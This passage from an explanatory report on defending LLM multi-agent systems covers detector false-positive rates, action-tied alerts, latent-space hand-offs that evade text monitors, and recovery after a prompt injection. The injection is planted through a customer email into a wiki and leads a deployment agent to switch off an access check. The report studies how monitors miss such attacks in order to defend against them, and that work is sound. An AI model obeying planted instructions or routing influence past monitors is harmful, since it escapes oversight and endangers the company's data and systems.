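Published results can hide this problem because attacks are so common in the tests. SAIGuard had 98% precision and 99% recall on memory attacks, in a test with three attacks among eight agents. If the same share of messages was hostile, those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1%. At the example company, the same detector would have a precision of about 0.5%.

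*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tests another graph detector by labelling the three agents with the highest anomaly scores as attackers. At the example company, that rule would label three of the four agents as attackers even when there was no attack.

A false-positive rate of 1% may also be optimistic. Chen and colleagues ran detectors designed for ordinary computers on 55 attacks and 60 runs of normal agent work. A detector that looks for unfamiliar sequences of system calls caught all 55 attacks but also flagged 58 of the normal runs. A decision tree flagged three normal runs, but it could assess only 23 attacks and caught 15 of those. Agents legitimately rewrite their own memory and settings, so a change to those files isn't suspicious in itself.

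#### Alerts tied to actions

The company would do better to concentrate on actions with serious consequences, such as payments, deployments, changes to access rights and external file transfers. Suppose 200 of the day's messages would trigger such an action, including all five malicious ones. The same detector, applied only to those 200, would raise about two false alarms and nearly five true ones.

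It would miss an attack that caused harm another way, such as by getting the knowledge agent to mention a salary in a reply. Monday's wiki page wouldn't raise an alert either. But Thursday's settings change would be on the list, and the source column would show that it drew on a customer's email. The company could then hold the change until an engineer reviewed it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar system called Cordon, which keeps outgoing actions in an outbox and checks their combined effect before releasing them.

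### When agents exchange numbers instead of words

Text monitors can only inspect messages that agents send as text. When a model reads a passage, it computes a large set of numbers for each word or word fragment and uses them to write its answer. Some newer systems pass these numbers straight to the next agent, so that agent doesn't have to read the passage again. A text monitor between the two agents then has no text to inspect.

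*Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a hand-off can carry harmful influence even when no hostile text appears in the run. The researchers reduced a four-agent system's accuracy on school mathematics from 87% to 3% in the most damaging setting by altering the numbers one agent passed to the next. An attacker would need access to the software that runs the models, so this is mainly a risk from a compromised host or supplier.

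An outsider can exploit these hand-offs without such access. In *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a small model read outside content and passed its internal numbers, through a translating program, to a model trained to resist prompt injection. The resistant model followed 0.4% of the planted instructions when it read the content itself, compared with about 30% when it received the numbers through the four default translators and 44% through another. Its training had prepared it to distrust outside text that it read itself, but in this case theLLM that read the text was the smaller one.

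The researchers also built a guard that corrects the incoming numbers. It largely restored the receiving model's refusals of harmful requests when an attacker controlled the sending model. But a resource-intensive attack that retrained the sending model to get past the guard still succeeded. All the tests used fairly small open models.

A company with such a system can still inspect the web page before the first model reads it and inspect the tool call the last model makes. This is another reason to tie alerts to actions.

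### Recovery after an attack

Yang and colleagues write that "containment is not recovery". If an engineer notices on Friday that the access check is off, shutting down the ticket agent would not remove the stranger's instruction, which is now in the wiki.

Researchers have studied recovery much less than prevention. Yang and colleagues found that defence papers evaluate it less directly than prevention or containment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, counted 27 works out of 435 (about 6%) that provide any way to roll back changes, although many of the 435 are not about security.

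The company first has to isolate the affected agent, keeping its memory and logs as evidence. Here that is the knowledge agent, which handles every request between the other three, so isolating it would stop all their joint work. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) reports that isolating flagged agents also disrupted group tasks in tests, with average completion scores of 0.83 with G-Safeguard and 0.78 with a similar detector. With a good log, the company could suspend only the tasks that had used the wiki page.

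The company should next revoke every credential that the agent held or passed on, and then check that the old ones no longer work, to avoid repeating Cline's mistake with its npm token. New passwords alone wouldn't prevent another attack like the export one, because the stranger never saw a password.

If the attack came through a tool, the company also has to remove the registry entry and uninstall the tool from each application that loaded it. It has to check every agent that read the tool's description, even if the agent never called the tool.

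#### Finding and repairing the copies

The wiki page may have spread by Friday. The knowledge agent could have quoted it in a reply, another agent could have saved the reply, and the wiki's search index would hold its own copy. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback should cover all discovered descendants of the bad record, such as summaries, and that researchers should measure its completeness against all of them. The source column lets the company search forwards from the email as well as backwards from the damage, but the search could miss any copy made without a source entry.

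To repair the files, the company needs backups that its agents can't change. When a separate account held the backups, Chen and colleagues correctly restored an agent's files after all eight attacks they tried. Recovery was impossible if the agent's own account could access the backups and the attack destroyed them too.

Restoring a backup also removes legitimate work done since the backup was made. The company has to choose a version from before the attack, which in this example means before 09:04 on Monday. Without the log, it might restore Wednesday's copy, which predates Thursday's change but already contains the planted instruction.

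PropGuard's repair method loses less work because it corrects the source and reruns only the steps that depended on it. When Yan and colleagues cut off the suspicious parts instead, the share of tasks defended successfully fell from 83% to 77% for false answers and from 97% to 87% for tool attacks.

#### Actions that can't be undone

Restoring files won't recall an email or reverse a payment. It can also cause a second payment, because after a restore an agent may repeat a request in slightly different words, and the payment service may treat it as new. *Always-On Agents* warns that a careless restore could also bring back a permission that the company had revoked.

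The company therefore needs a record of irreversible actions that survives a restore. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes ACRFence, which keeps such a record and checks it after a restore so that the agent doesn't repeat an action by mistake. If it is unclear whether a payment went through, the agent should wait for confirmation from the payment service before trying again.

#### Checking that the repair worked

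The company should then test the repaired system. Engineers can turn the access check back on in a test copy, ask Thursday's question again and see whether the deployment agent tries to turn the check off. They should also ask related questions in different words, since a surviving summary might not contain the phrase "export faults". They can confirm that the services reject revoked logins and that each agent's tools match the approved digests.

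A clean result covers only the copies and questions the engineers thought to check. If the instruction reappears a month later, they have to start a new search from that copy and check everything agents have written since reading it.
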